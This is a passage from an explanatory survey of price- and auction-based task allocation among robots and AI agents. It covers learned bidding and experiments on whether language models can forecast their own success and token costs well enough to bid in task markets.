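If the step is too large, the price can oscillate. With a step of 2.5 in the charging example, the first update raises the price from 0 to 5. R and S then request one slot each, T requests none, and two slots stay empty. The next update returns the price to 0, and the market alternates between six requests and two forever. Oscillation can also occur across several resources. *Coordinated Online Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Coupled Constraints* (2020) describes agents that all pick the least congested resource, drive up its price, and then all switch to the next one, exceeding capacity limits in the process.

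Smaller steps help but take longer. Another option is damping, which moves the posted price only part of the way towards the newly calculated one. With a single resource whose total use falls steadily as its price rises, the price-setter can find the right price by bisection. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) does this to share a budget of reasoning tokens, the text a language model generates while working on a problem, among many queries. The method tries the middle of a price range, keeps the upper half if total use is over budget and the lower half if not, and repeats. This is easy when one owner can calculate every response to a price before anyone acts.

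Even after the price settles, the value from the pricing calculation may exceed the best achievable welfare. Suppose three robots each need two slots to do a job worth 10, and only three slots are free. Only one robot can work, for a welfare of 10. Below a price of 5 per slot all three robots want to work, above 5 none do, and at exactly 5 they are indifferent. The pricing calculation gives a value of 15, as if one and a half robots worked, because it enforces the slot limit only on average. The loss from rounding stays at half a job however large the team is, so the loss per robot is inversely proportional to the number of robots.

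Chance adds a larger gap. If robots' needs vary independently, the number wanting a slot at a given price typically differs from its average by an amount that grows with the square root of the team's size, N. Zhang, Hong and Wang (2025), in *ID policy (with reassignment) is asymptotically optimal for heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs*, analyse a policy that solves the averaged problem to find each agent's ideal action. It then goes through the agents in a fixed order and lets as many as the budget allows take their ideal actions. They prove that the policy's shortfall per agent is at most of order 1/√N, even when all the agents differ. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, reduce the gap to order 1/N for identical agents under extra conditions. The remaining gap comes from rounding to whole actions. Both results assume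 that the planner knows how every agent's situation evolves and what it earns, so errors in learned values would add to these gaps.

Indifference is a more serious problem when every task needs regular attention. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one robot that has to cover two areas. The robot stays in the area with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, it gets the same reward whether it splits its time or stays put. Agorio and colleagues therefore train policies that work for any set of rewards and then keep changing the rewards. A neglected area's reward rises until a robot goes there, then falls. In simulation, five robots patrolled six regions this way, although each saw only its own position and exchanged one-bit messages over an unreliable network.

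### Learned prices at Amazon

The largest tests of learned prices come from Amazon's work on buying stock. In *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024), a policy trained with reinforcement learning makes separate buying decisions for each product. Another agent, the coordinator, is a neural network that forecasts the storage prices needed to keep total stock within a limit. Each product's reward falls by the price times the space its stock occupies.

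The test replayed a year of data on 250,000 products against 100 invented paths for the storage limit. Rewards were scaled so that a conventional buying rule scores 100. With no limit enforced, the learned policy scored 102.1 and exceeded the limit by an average of 31.4%. With the learned prices, it scored 100.7 and exceeded the limit by 2.4%. The conventional rule, with prices from a standard planning method, scored 99.1 and exceeded the limit by 5.3%. These results are good evidence for using prices in general, but weaker evidence for learned prices over calculated ones, because the two systems also used different buying policies.

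A learned price-setter has to anticipate how agents will respond, and that depends on which agents are present. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Ready from Day 1*, found that products differ widely in how strongly they react to a price, so a price that restrains one mix of products may not restrain another. Their price-setter receives a summary of the current mix. In simulation, its average overshoot was 1.6%, compared with 2.0% for a version given only aggregate figures, and a sample of 20,000 products was enough to set prices for 500,000. The overshoot still exceeded 10% in about one in ten of the weeks when the limit was likely to bind.

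In Wang and colleagues' system, the product policies respond to the price without trying to influence it. Wellman and Wurman (1998), in *Market-aware agents for a multiagent world*, make this a condition of the approach, since a price can replace all the information an agent needs about the others if the agent's own effect on the price is negligible. A large buyer that notices its effect may request less than it wants in order to keep the price down.

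Whether an agent learns to do this depends partly on how its owner trains it. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (2026) trains simulated electricity traders in two ways, one where the learning update treats the price as fixed and one where each agent learns to pursue its own interest strategically. An owner of a whole team can train every agent the first way.

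### When no supporting prices exist

Suppose there are two agents, A and B, and two tasks, X and Y. A values the pair at 3 and either task alone at 0, perhaps because the tasks yield a reward only when both are done. B values either task at 2 and gains nothing from a second. The best division gives both tasks to A, for a total welfare of 3. B will buy neither task only if each costs at least 2, so the pair must cost at least 4. A will pay at most 3, so no prices for X and Y support this division.

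No other division has supporting prices either, because such prices can only support a division with the highest welfare. A price-setter who adjusts prices by excess demand would therefore cycle. Once the pair costs more than 3, A drops out, and B takes one task and leaves the other. The unwanted task's price falls until B switches to it, and then the first task's price falls too. When the pair costs less than 3 again, A returns and both agents want the cheaper task, so its price rises again.

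The problem comes from A's valuation, which violates a condition called gross substitutes. Kelso and Crawford stated the condition in 1982, and *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* sets it out. An agent's valuation satisfies gross substitutes if raising the prices of some tasks never makes the agent drop a task whose price has not changed. When X and Y each cost 1, A wants both. If the price of X rises to 2.50, A drops both, although the price of Y has not changed. Kelso and Crawford proved that supporting prices exist whenever every agent satisfies the condition. Agents that can do only one task each always satisfy it, but a robot that wants two deliveries because they are on the same street may not.

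Gul and Stacchetti proved a converse in 1999. If an agent's valuation violates the condition, it can be grouped with other agents who all satisfy the condition so that no supporting prices exist. A single agent with complementary tasks can therefore be enough to rule out supporting prices, as A does here. Both theorems assume that an agent's willingness to pay does not depend on how much money it has, which may not hold for agents that carry earnings from one sale to the next. *The Equilibrium Existence Duality* (2020) shows that in such cases it is sufficient for valuations to satisfy net substitutability, a related condition that excludes the effect of price changes on the agent's wealth.

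Pricing bundles solves the problem in the example. If the pair and each single task are all priced at 2.50, A takes the pair and B takes nothing. But, as in a bundle auction, there are soon too many bundles to value one by one, and an agent that learns from experience would need trials with many of them. The method in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) avoids valuing each bundle separately by using a model of each agent's decision problem and solving for the allocation and the agents' plans together.

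Bidding can also require a lot of communication. *Combinatorial Auctions Do Need Modest Interaction* (2017) notes that writing out a full valuation can take a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items, though going back and forth can cut this sharply. In *Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction*, Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren (2013) prove that reaching even an approximately efficient allocation can take exponentially more communication if every bidder reports only once than if bidders interact over a few rounds. They offer this as a formal version of Hayek's argument. The result favours posted prices over sealed reports, since an agent answering a price reveals only what it wants at that price. It does not solve the problem of pricing tasks individually when they are complementary.

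### Bounties

A task's price can also rise until an agent finishes it. Wicke, Freelan and Luke's *Bounty Hunters and Multiagent Task Allocation* (2015) borrows the idea from American bail bondsmen, who offer a reward for catching a client who has fled. A "bondsman" program posts tasks with bounties that grow over time. Several agents may pursue the same task, and the first to finish collects the bounty offered when it committed to the task.

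The agents begin with no idea which tasks suit them. Each one keeps two estimates for every type of task, the time it takes and the chance of finishing first, and usually picks the task with the highest value of

(bounty ÷ expected time) × chance of success

A bounty of 120 for a job that takes 40 steps with an estimated 50% chance of success scores 1.5. If another agent finishes first, the estimate falls to 40% at the learning rate used in the experiments, and the score drops to 1.2. The initial estimates are optimistic, so agents try everything at least once.

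Bounties that rise too fast reward agents for waiting. Suppose a bounty starts at b and rises by r per step, and the job takes m steps. An agent that starts at once earns b/m per step. If it waits n steps first, it earns (b + nr)/(n + m) per step, which is no better as long as r is at most b/m. Wicke and colleagues started bounties at 100 for jobs lasting up to about 100 steps, so they raised them by 1 per step. At 2 per step, a lone agent could wait 100 steps before starting a 100-step job and earn 1.5 per step instead of 1.

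In their simulation, four agents fetched balls scattered over a field. Wicke and colleagues found no existing auction method that fitted the setting, so they compared bounties with "auction-like" versions in which one agent owned each task until it finished. The score was the total of all outstanding bounties, and lower was better:

| Setting | Bounties | Auction-like matching |
|---|---|---|
| Stable conditions | 3,408 | 3,408 |
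| Two extra agents at a tenth of normal speed | 5,625 | 7,334 |
| Some tasks unexpectedly slow for one agent | 3,497 | 3,762 |

Under stable conditions, agents choosing at random scored 6,140. Bounties did better in the other two settings because a fast agent could overtake a slow one, while exclusive ownership left the task with the slow one. This counts against exclusive ownership more than against auctions, since the robot teams described earlier could auction a failed robot's tasks again. Letting agents abandon a task for a better one worsened the score from 3,558 to 4,178, though an agent that switched also had to start again from its corner.

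A bounty's size reflects how long a task has waited, which may have little to do with the value of finishing it. If a task costs the group more than it brings in, its bounty will still rise until some agent finds it profitable, unless the bondsman caps the bounty at the task's value.

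## Training agents to bid

A bounty hunter does one task at a time, so it can learn the value of each type of task separately. Learning these values is harder for a robot that holds several tasks, because the value of a new task depends on the rest of its schedule.

### From a learned value to a bid

Let V(T) be the total reward, after costs, that an agent expects from a set of tasks T if it does them in the best order. Its valuation of a new task j is the difference that j makes:

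V(T with j) − V(T)

Suppose two robots work along a straight road, earning 10 for each delivery and losing 1 for each kilometre they travel. Robot R is at the 0 km mark and already has a delivery to make at 6 km. Robot S is idle at 11 km. A new delivery at 8 km comes up for sale.

| Robot | Value with the new delivery | Value without it | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 20 − 8 = 12 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 |
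| S | 10 − 3 = 7 | 0 | 7 |

R wins, although S is 5 km closer, because the delivery adds only 2 km to a trip that R is making anyway.

The zero in the table assumes that S would otherwise earn nothing. If new orders often arrive near S, and S can expect to earn 2 by staying free for them, its bid should be 5. An agent's opportunity cost is what it gives up by taking a task. In *Learning Opportunity Costs in Multi-Robot Market Based Planners*, Schneider, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2005) proposed learning this cost because it is difficult to compute, and tried the idea on simulated Mars rovers. *Learning-enhanced Market-based Task Allocation for Disaster Response* applies a similar correction to robots that fight fires with deadlines. Robots with ordinary bids anticipated the next fire poorly and incurred many penalties. Adjusting the bids with a regression on past experience avoided many of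 these penalties.

Reinforcement learning suits this formula because V is an expected total of future rewards, like a Q-value. However, subtracting one estimate from another can magnify their errors. If R estimates its two values as 11.4 and 4.6 instead of 12 and 4, each estimate is off by 0.6, but R's bid drops from 8 to 6.8. S then wins, and the team loses 1.

### Deep Auction

Deep Auction, a method from 2022, uses learned values in the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which robots settle bids among themselves without an auctioneer. Its test case is drone delivery, where each customer accepts a parcel only within a time window and wind makes the drones' speed vary. The value of a list of customers is therefore an average over many possible flights, and the time needed to compute it exactly grows exponentially with the length of the list.

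Deep Auction instead trains two neural networks on random lists of customers. One picks the next customer to visit, and the other, the critic, estimates what a drone will earn from a given list. A critic is usually used only to train the first network, but this one also produces the bids by comparing its estimates for a drone's list with and without the new customer. Because this makes its accuracy more important, the critic trains alone for 50 more rounds after the two networks train together for 100.

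Errors in the critic could make a drone's bids rise as its list grows, and the bidding might then never settle. To prevent this, a drone never announces a bid above the lowest one already on its list. If it holds customers at bids of 0.9 and 0.7 and values a third at 0.8, it announces 0.7.

The tests compared Deep Auction with the ordinary bundle algorithm and with a learned central planner that directs all the drones. The figures are average rewards over 1,000 random problems, with each customer worth 1. "Random" is the largest of three levels of speed variation.

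| Drones, customers | Speed | Deep Auction | Bundle algorithm | Central planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10 | Constant | 8.42 | 8.55 | 9.02 |
| 2, 10 | Random | 8.17 | 6.76 | 8.68 |
| 4, 20 | Constant | 18.04 | 18.78 | 19.08 |
| 4, 20 | Random | 17.18 | 13.94 | 18.37 |
| 10, 50 | Constant | 46.93 | 48.24 | 48.07 |
| 10, 50 | Random | 45.47 | 34.28 | 46.91 |

At constant speed, Deep Auction earned 1.5% to 3.9% less than the bundle algorithm. But it ran faster, and the difference in running time grew with the number of customers, because the bundle algorithm tries each new customer at every position in a drone's route.

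When speeds were random, Deep Auction earned up to a third more than the bundle algorithm. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of learning, because the bundle algorithm planned as if speed were constant. In smaller tests, with two drones and at most five customers, a version of the bundle algorithm that averaged over sampled flight times did about as well as bids based on exactly solved values, but took much longer. Learning seems to have helped mainly by making bids that account for wind quick to compute.

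### Own reward or the team's

Deep Auction learns values and then calculates bids from them. An agent can also learn its bids directly by trying different ones and seeing what reward follows, so the choice of reward shapes the bids.

Suppose A values a task at 10 and B values it at 6 in a second-price auction. If each agent's reward is its own profit, B has reason to bid 6. If both agents instead receive the team's total value as their reward, B gets 10 when A wins and only 6 when B wins, so B learns to bid less than A. When A bids 10, B gets the same reward from bidding 0, 3 or 9. The task still goes to the right agent, but the price, which is B's bid, no longer reflects how much B values the task.

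In *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (2021), Wen, Xu and colleagues trained a pair of bidders twice, once on individual rewards and once on a shared team reward. The bidders bought advertising slots from fixed budgets, and payments reduced their budgets but not their rewards. At the largest total budget, the pair trained on individual rewards won slots worth 56 to 58 in total, depending on how the budget was split, and paid 69 to 85. The pair trained on the team reward won slots worth 64 and paid 26 to 30.

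The own-reward agents had no use for leftover money, so the one with more budget bid aggressively and took slots that the other valued more. The team-reward agents let the slots go mostly to whoever valued them more and learned to bid low to save budget. When one owner runs the whole team, low payments do no harm, and the team reward looks like the better choice. But neither set of prices is a good guide to what another slot would be worth, because the own-reward prices reflect spare budget and the team-reward prices reflect agents with no reason to compete.

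Wen and colleagues also tried a mixture, in which higher bids earned agents larger shares of the team's total reward. A "temperature" setting controlled how much larger. With bids of 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 56% and 44% at a temperature of 4. A second set of learners, used only during training, set a minimum bid for each agent, and an agent that bid less received nothing.

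On logged auctions from the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, with unequal budgets, the results were:

| Reward in training | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| Team's | 103.0 | 52.9 |
| Mixture with minimum bids | 103.4 | 69.0 |

In a five-day live test on 1% of traffic, the mixture raised welfare by 4.6% over training each agent on its own reward, and lowered revenue by 3.9%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simpler mixture, also at Alibaba, in which each agent's reward is its own purchases plus the total across all advertisers. Without that total in the reward, thousands of agents learning separately bid up one another's costs.

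### Learning only from wins

An agent learns what a task is worth only by doing it, so it tends to correct overestimates but may never correct an underestimate. Suppose a type of delivery is worth 7 to A on average, and the best rival always bids 5. A's first two deliveries run into traffic and bring in 4 and 2, so A estimates the value at 3. It bids 3 from then on, loses every sale and never gets a third observation, forgoing an average profit of 2 each time. If the first two deliveries had gone unusually well and left the estimate at 10, A would have kept winning, and later deliveries would have brought the estimate down.

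Weed, Perchet and Rigollet (2015), in *Online learning in repeated auctions*, deal with this by adding a bonus to the bid. For second-price auctions with values between 0 and 1, the agent bids

average value so far + √(3 ln t / 2w)

or 1 if that is lower, where t is the number of sales so far and w is the number the agent has won. After 1,000 sales, the bonus is 0.46 for an agent with 50 wins and 0.14 for one with 500. While the agent keeps losing, t grows and w does not, so the bonus rises until the agent either wins again or reaches the maximum bid.

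Because the winner pays the rival's bid, the bonus does harm only when that bid falls between the agent's true value and its inflated bid. In a first-price auction, the agent would pay the bonus every time it won. Weed and colleagues prove that over T sales the agent's expected loss, compared with always bidding the true average, is at most about 2√(6T ln T). This bound is about 0.15 per sale over 10,000 sales and 0.02 per sale over a million.

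The proof assumes that the average value stays fixed, but a reinforcement learner improves with practice, so its early results may understate what it could earn now. A value can also depend on the agent's own wins. In *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values*, Heymann and Sakhi (2026) study a bidder whose value depends on the time since its last win and who sees only aggregate results at the end. They show that a bonus-style method still learns to bid nearly optimally.

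*Optimal No-regret Learning in Repeated First-price Auctions* (2020) considers auctions where bidders see only the highest bid after each sale. A losing bidder therefore learns how much it needed to bid to win, but the winner doesn't learn how much less it could have bid and still won.

Agents learning to bid also benefit from a sensible starting estimate. In *Market-Based Dynamic Task Allocation using Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning*, Gurzoni, Tonidandel and Bianchi built a robot soccer team whose players bid for roles such as attacker and defender, using learned Q-values as bids. Every robot received the same reward, +100 for a goal scored and −100 for a goal conceded. At first the robots bid more or less at random, and the simulated team scored 6.2 goals per match, compared with 8.6 using hand-written bids. The learned bids overtook the hand-written ones after about 7,000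 games and reached more than 13 goals per match after 17,000. Using the hand-written bids as an initial bias removed the early deficit.

Gurzoni and colleagues then copied the learned values into real robots. The team scored 7.7 goals per match after 10,000 simulated games, compared with 3.1 for the same team without auctions.

A simulator can replay an auction with a different winner. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* does this with three language-model agents (a logger, a miner and a smith) that bid for turns in the video game Minecraft. When at least two agents want a turn, the training program saves the game and redraws the winner's bid, up to three times, until it falls below the runner-up's. The runner-up then takes the turn, and the game continues to the end. Of the original and redrawn bids, the one that led to more reward is marked as preferred for training.

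The agents scored 15.4 on average before this stage of training. Trained bidding alone raised the score to 21.5, trained actions alone to 27.2, and both together to 41.5. The standard errors are between 4 and 6, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the agents seem to gain more from good bidding once they are good at the work. Robots on real streets cannot replay a situation with a different robot doing the job.

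### Rivals that keep changing

An agent's rivals are usually learning too, so a bid that used to win may start to lose. This change looks random to an agent that sees only its own bids and rewards.

A common remedy is to train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses bids using only what the agent can observe after training. The critic estimates future reward and can use information from the whole team, including the other agents' bids. Since the critic only guides the actor's training, the team can discard it afterwards and work without a central computer.

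Jin, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, trained three agents, each bidding on behalf of a group of merchants, in a simulator built from the logs of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. When the critic received every agent's bid, two of the three groups earned more than with a similar method whose critic did not, and the third earned less.

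The shared critic did not stop agents from crowding one another out. Total revenue was highest with three or four agents and fell as Jin and colleagues increased the number to 30, even though more agents should have allowed finer control over bids. The agents bid high early, ran out of budget and left cheaper auctions to the few that remained.

Designers must also decide what the actor observes. In Wen and colleagues' simple setting, a bidder sees its remaining budget, the value of the slot and the time left. Jin and colleagues' bidders also see what every agent has spent and earned so far, which requires a shared record. In *MAGNNET* (Ratnabala, Fedoseev and colleagues, 2025), each vehicle sees its travel time to every task and can exchange information with neighbouring vehicles. Seeing more can help agents avoid clashes, but it requires more communication.

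### A learned bidder in the bundle algorithm

In *Auction-Consensus Algorithm with Learned Bidding Scheme for Multi-Robot Systems*, Rodriguez, Tarawneh and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed scoring formula in the consensus-based bundle algorithm with a trained actor, a neural network, and left the exchange of bids unchanged. The network takes the robot's own records as input, including each task's distance from the robot and from its current route, and outputs a bid for every task.

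The network trained on 1,000 random maps with five robots and 10 to 20 tasks. The critic had access to the whole map. The robots shared a single reward that increased with shorter total travel, more tasks covered, and closer agreement with the best possible assignment. An exact solver had to find that assignment for each training map, which is feasible only for small teams.

The tests used 1,000 new maps for each team size from 5 to 20 robots, with two to four tasks per robot. The score was the shortest possible total distance divided by the distance the team travelled, so a score of 90% means the team travelled 11% further than necessary.

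The simplest network, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, had a median score of about 90% with five robots and 87% with twenty. A network with a memory of earlier bidding rounds beat the ordinary algorithm by about five points with five robots, but by almost nothing with twenty. Two designs based on the transformer, the architecture behind language models, were unstable in training, and Rodriguez and colleagues left them out of the final comparison.

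The simple network's scores exclude maps on which the robots never agreed on an allocation, which were 95 of the 1,000 maps with five robots and 7 with twenty. Nothing forced the learned bids to have the diminishing returns that guarantee agreement. A cap like Deep Auction's might have prevented these failures. The network with memory is more usable because its robots always reached an allocation, but it was slow. Its slower cases took 11 to 13 rounds, compared with 6 to 9 for the ordinary algorithm and up to 21 for the simple network.

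A better hand-written bidding rule improved scores more than learning did. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026), robots bid on groups of neighbouring tasks, based mainly on the distance from the end of their route to the group. They could also split groups or take them from one another. On the same kind of maps, the median score was about 97% for every team size, compared with 81% to 84% for the ordinary algorithm. The bidding settled at least as quickly. These tests assumed that every robot could communicate with every other.

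The learned bidder may have lacked the right information. In the earlier study, Rodriguez and colleagues suggested giving the network a measure of how close tasks are to one another, which is what the grouping rule relies on. The case for learning is stronger in problems like soccer, where nobody knows how to write a good rule.

### Larger teams

The fading lead of the network with memory fits a wider pattern in which performance drops as teams grow. In Ratnabala and colleagues' tests, each vehicle requests a task, and when several request the same one, the vehicle with the shortest travel time gets it. Total travel time was the shortest possible with 4 vehicles, but 1.5% longer than that with 8, 2% longer with 12 and 26% longer with 20. The share of tasks that went to exactly one vehicle fell from 100% to 80%. The average gap they report, about 7.5%, is much smaller than the gap for the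 largest team.

An agent that learns its bids directly adapts them to the number of agents it trained with. In a larger team, more agents compete for each task, and bidding habits that worked in a small team may produce clashes. Deep Auction avoids part of this problem because each drone learns only the value of its own task list, which does not depend on the number of other drones. At constant speed, it fell short of the bundle algorithm by 1.5% with two drones, 3.9% with four and 2.7% with ten. The tests of the two approaches are too different for a direct comparison, but these results are a reason to learn values and calculate the bids from them.

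Extra agents can also help without further training when only one acts at a time. In the Minecraft experiment, the three agents produced a furnace in at least one of three attempts in about 66% of worlds. Running four copies of each agent raised this share to about 91%. Each copy added another candidate for the next turn rather than taking on part of a batch of tasks.

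## Whether language models can price their own work

Soccer robots and delivery drones learned what tasks were worth through thousands of practice runs. A language model can estimate its chance of success and its cost from a buyer's description of the job, without any practice on the task. Fradkin and Krishnan built MarketBench to test whether these estimates are good enough to run a market on.

### How much an agent has to know

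Fradkin and Krishnan's two-agent model is purely algebraic and assumes that each agent knows exactly which tasks it can do. They prove that, with this knowledge, the market never does worse than using one agent for everything or running both at once. In the earlier example, a task is worth 10, the cheap agent costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and the better agent costs 4 and succeeds 80% of the time. Under the same assumption, the market earns 6.9 per task, compared with 4 for either agent alone.

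An agent can be useful to the market with much less insight. Suppose only the cheap agent can predict whether it will succeed at a task, and it is right 80% of the time. It takes the half of tasks where it expects to succeed, and earns the buyer 10 × 0.8 − 1 = 7 on each. The better agent takes the other half and earns 10 × 0.8 − 4 = 4 on each. The average per task is 5.5. If the cheap agent were right only half the time, the average would fall back to 4.

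The market needs forecasts that are calibrated and also higher for the tasks an agent can do than for the ones it can't. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds at 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. An agent that answers "50%" for every task may be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help the buyer tell which tasks it can do.

### From a forecast to an ask

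Suppose an agent receives its ask if it succeeds, pays a penalty if it fails, and bears the cost of its tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) either way. If its chance of success is p, its expected profit is p × ask − token cost − penalty × (1 − p). The profit is zero when

ask = (token cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

Now take two agents that each spend $0.10 on tokens and face MarketBench's penalty of $2:

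| Agent | Real chance of success | Chance it believes | Its ask | Ask it needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 80% | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| Overconfident | 60% | 95% | $0.21 | $1.50 |

The overconfident agent wins. Under a second-price rule, it receives the other agent's ask of $0.63 when it succeeds, so it loses about $0.53 per task on average. The buyer gets a finished task 60% of the time instead of 80%. The payment rule can't prevent this because the agent is honestly reporting a mistaken belief, not deliberately overclaiming.

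Errors in confidence affect the ask much more here than errors in cost. If the accurate agent thought its tokens would cost $0.01 rather than $0.10, its ask would fall from $0.63 to $0.51. If it instead raised its estimate of p to 95%, the ask would fall to $0.21.

### Six models' forecasts

MarketBench's first version uses 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Each comes with tests that show whether a fix works. Before starting, a model saw the problem and the test commands, and had to estimate its chance of solving the task in one attempt and the number of tokens it would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared the answers with real runs:

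| Model | Forecast success | Real success | Forecast tokens | Real tokens | Simulated auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
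| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The models' actual success rates differed by about 5 percentage points, while the success rates they forecast differed by about 31. Only the two Claude models forecast better than a rule that gives every task the average chance of success, and the better of the two reduced the squared error by 6%. The models typically forecast about a fifth of the tokens they actually used.

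The wording of the question may explain some of the underconfidence. It asked about "one attempt", while in the real runs the models could run the tests and revise their work.

The last column comes from a simulation in which each auction had a single bidder. Fradkin and Krishnan used the formula above to calculate the model's ask from its forecasts, and drew the buyer's maximum price at random between $0 and $1. If the ask was below that maximum, the model won and was paid the maximum.

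The formula accounts for most of the pattern. At Gemini's average forecast of 92.9%, its ask is about $0.15 before token costs, which wins about 85% of the time. A forecast below two thirds produces an ask above $1, which never wins. The three GPT models' average forecasts are below two thirds, so they won only on tasks where they were more confident than usual. The asks reflected confidence far more than ability. GPT-5.2 solved the same share of tasks as Gemini but won only 5.4% of its auctions.

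Underconfidence also lost more money than overconfidence. GPT-5.2, which was underconfident, earned $0.006 per task, while a bidder that knew which tasks it could solve would have earned $0.385. Gemini, which was overconfident, earned $0.303 out of a possible $0.391. This result depends on the set-up, in which the models could do about four in five tasks and Gemini had no rival to displace. Overconfidence would cost more on harder tasks. The result also depends on the size of the penalty, and Fradkin and Krishnan did not test how much the results change with the range of price limits.

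They tried giving each model a short summary of its record on the other tasks, including its success rate, its usual over- or underconfidence, and how far it tended to underestimate tokens. The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the real 79.0%, and the typical gap between confidence and results fell from 10.7 points to 6.2. Average profit still fell from $0.085 per task to $0.082. Strange Loop Canon's *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a post the two wrote for Krishnan's blog, explains that the summary describes how good a model is in general, while the market needs information about how good it is at the particular task.

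### Fifty live tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models bid for 50 of the tasks and then do the work. A program gave each bid a score,

p × (value of the task − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

where p is the model's own forecast, and assigned the task to the highest score. If that model failed, the next-best bidder got one attempt. The penalty grew with p, to make overconfidence costlier. But the score multiplies the penalty by the model's own forecast of failure, so a higher forecast still helps a bid. Raising p from 80% to 95% raises the penalty by about a tenth and cuts its weight in the score to a quarter.

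| Who chose the model | Tasks solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market | 29 |
| Market, run again | 23 |
| Market, with each model's past record in its bidding prompt | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Nobody: GPT-5.2 made both attempts | 24 |

The central router, GPT-5.2-pro, read the tasks and a description of the available models and picked a model for each task. It had the same six models and time limits as the market.

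Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, more than the gap between the router and any of the market runs. Chance alone would produce some of this difference. If every task were a coin toss, the number solved out of 50 would have a standard deviation of about 3.5, and the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 5. Reliably detecting a real difference of 8 percentage points would take roughly 600 tasks per method, or fewer if the methods were run on the same tasks. So the test can't show whether the router was better than the market, or whether the past records helped. Even the first run's lead over GPT-5.2 alone is uncertain, because the market solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 missed and missed 6 that GPT-5.2 solved, a split that chance would often produce.

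Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the poor rerun mainly to Gemini, which won tasks with low asks and high forecasts and then failed them. This fits the simulation, though the noise would be enough to explain the drop.

A sample of 50 can show large effects, and the largest came from the models' working conditions. In the live test, where the models could not run code, GPT-5.2 solved 24 tasks. It solved 37 when it had a command line and test results. In another set-up, with a coding tool and twice the time, it solved 35 and used about 55 times as many tokens as the whole market.

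When an agent can choose between a cheap attempt and an expensive one, an ask with one price and one chance of success doesn't show both options. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time if it spends $1 and 70% if it spends $5. For a task worth $10, the cheap attempt is better, with an average gain of $4 compared with $2. For a task worth $30, the expensive attempt is better, with an average gain of $16 compared with $14. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually bid a list of success rates at different budgets, but only once they can forecast a single success rate well.

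### A market against a manager

The router in the live test only picked a model for each task. Many agent systems use a central model that also splits the work into parts, delegates them and combines the results. In *Why Coase needs Hayek*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, the researcher Krishnan tested this arrangement and a market on 15 tasks that he wrote by hand. In the market, three models bid for each task, a judge scored the answer, and the models' reputations carried over from task to task. In the other arrangement, the central model split each task among three workers, had their work criticised and then revised it.

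| Method | Average score out of 10 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |
| One strong model alone | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Central model with workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |

The market scored 7.1 on the five reasoning tasks, compared with 5.1 for the single model and 5.2 for the central one. Much of the gap came from one probability problem, which only the market runs got right. The single model did best on the coding tasks because the work needed one consistent design. The market sent most coding work to GPT-5.2, and 4 of its 15 coding runs ended without any model taking the job.

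Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the three methods, as Krishnan acknowledges. The market's advantage came from giving a different model a second attempt after a failure, which suggests a use for markets of weak bidders, but a simple rule could do the same without bids. The central model's extra cost came from splitting and recombining work, which is harder than assigning it. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether prices carry useful information.

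### Correcting the bidder's confidence

If the bidder's own forecast is the weak point, the market can correct it before using it. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, do this for questions that take several steps. A planning model splits a question into at most four steps, and a program merges the ones that depend closely on each other. Every suitable model then rates its confidence in each step from 0 to 1. A correction fitted on public benchmarks, where the right answers are known, converts the rating into an estimated chance of success, p. The correction varies with the kind of task. The model's bid is

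p^γ − β × cost

where cost combines price and speed on a scale from 0 to 1, β sets how much cost matters, and γ, which is at most 1, shrinks differences between high confidences. Take γ as 1. A model with p = 0.80 and a cost of 0.9 competes with one with p = 0.75 and a cost of 0.2. If β is 0.001, the first wins, by 0.799 to 0.750. If β is 0.1, the second wins, by 0.73 to 0.71. Nobody pays these bids, so Agora is an auction only in the sense that the highest bid gets the work.

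Zhou and colleagues compared the auction with and without the correction. The figures are percentages of tasks done correctly:

| Benchmark | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
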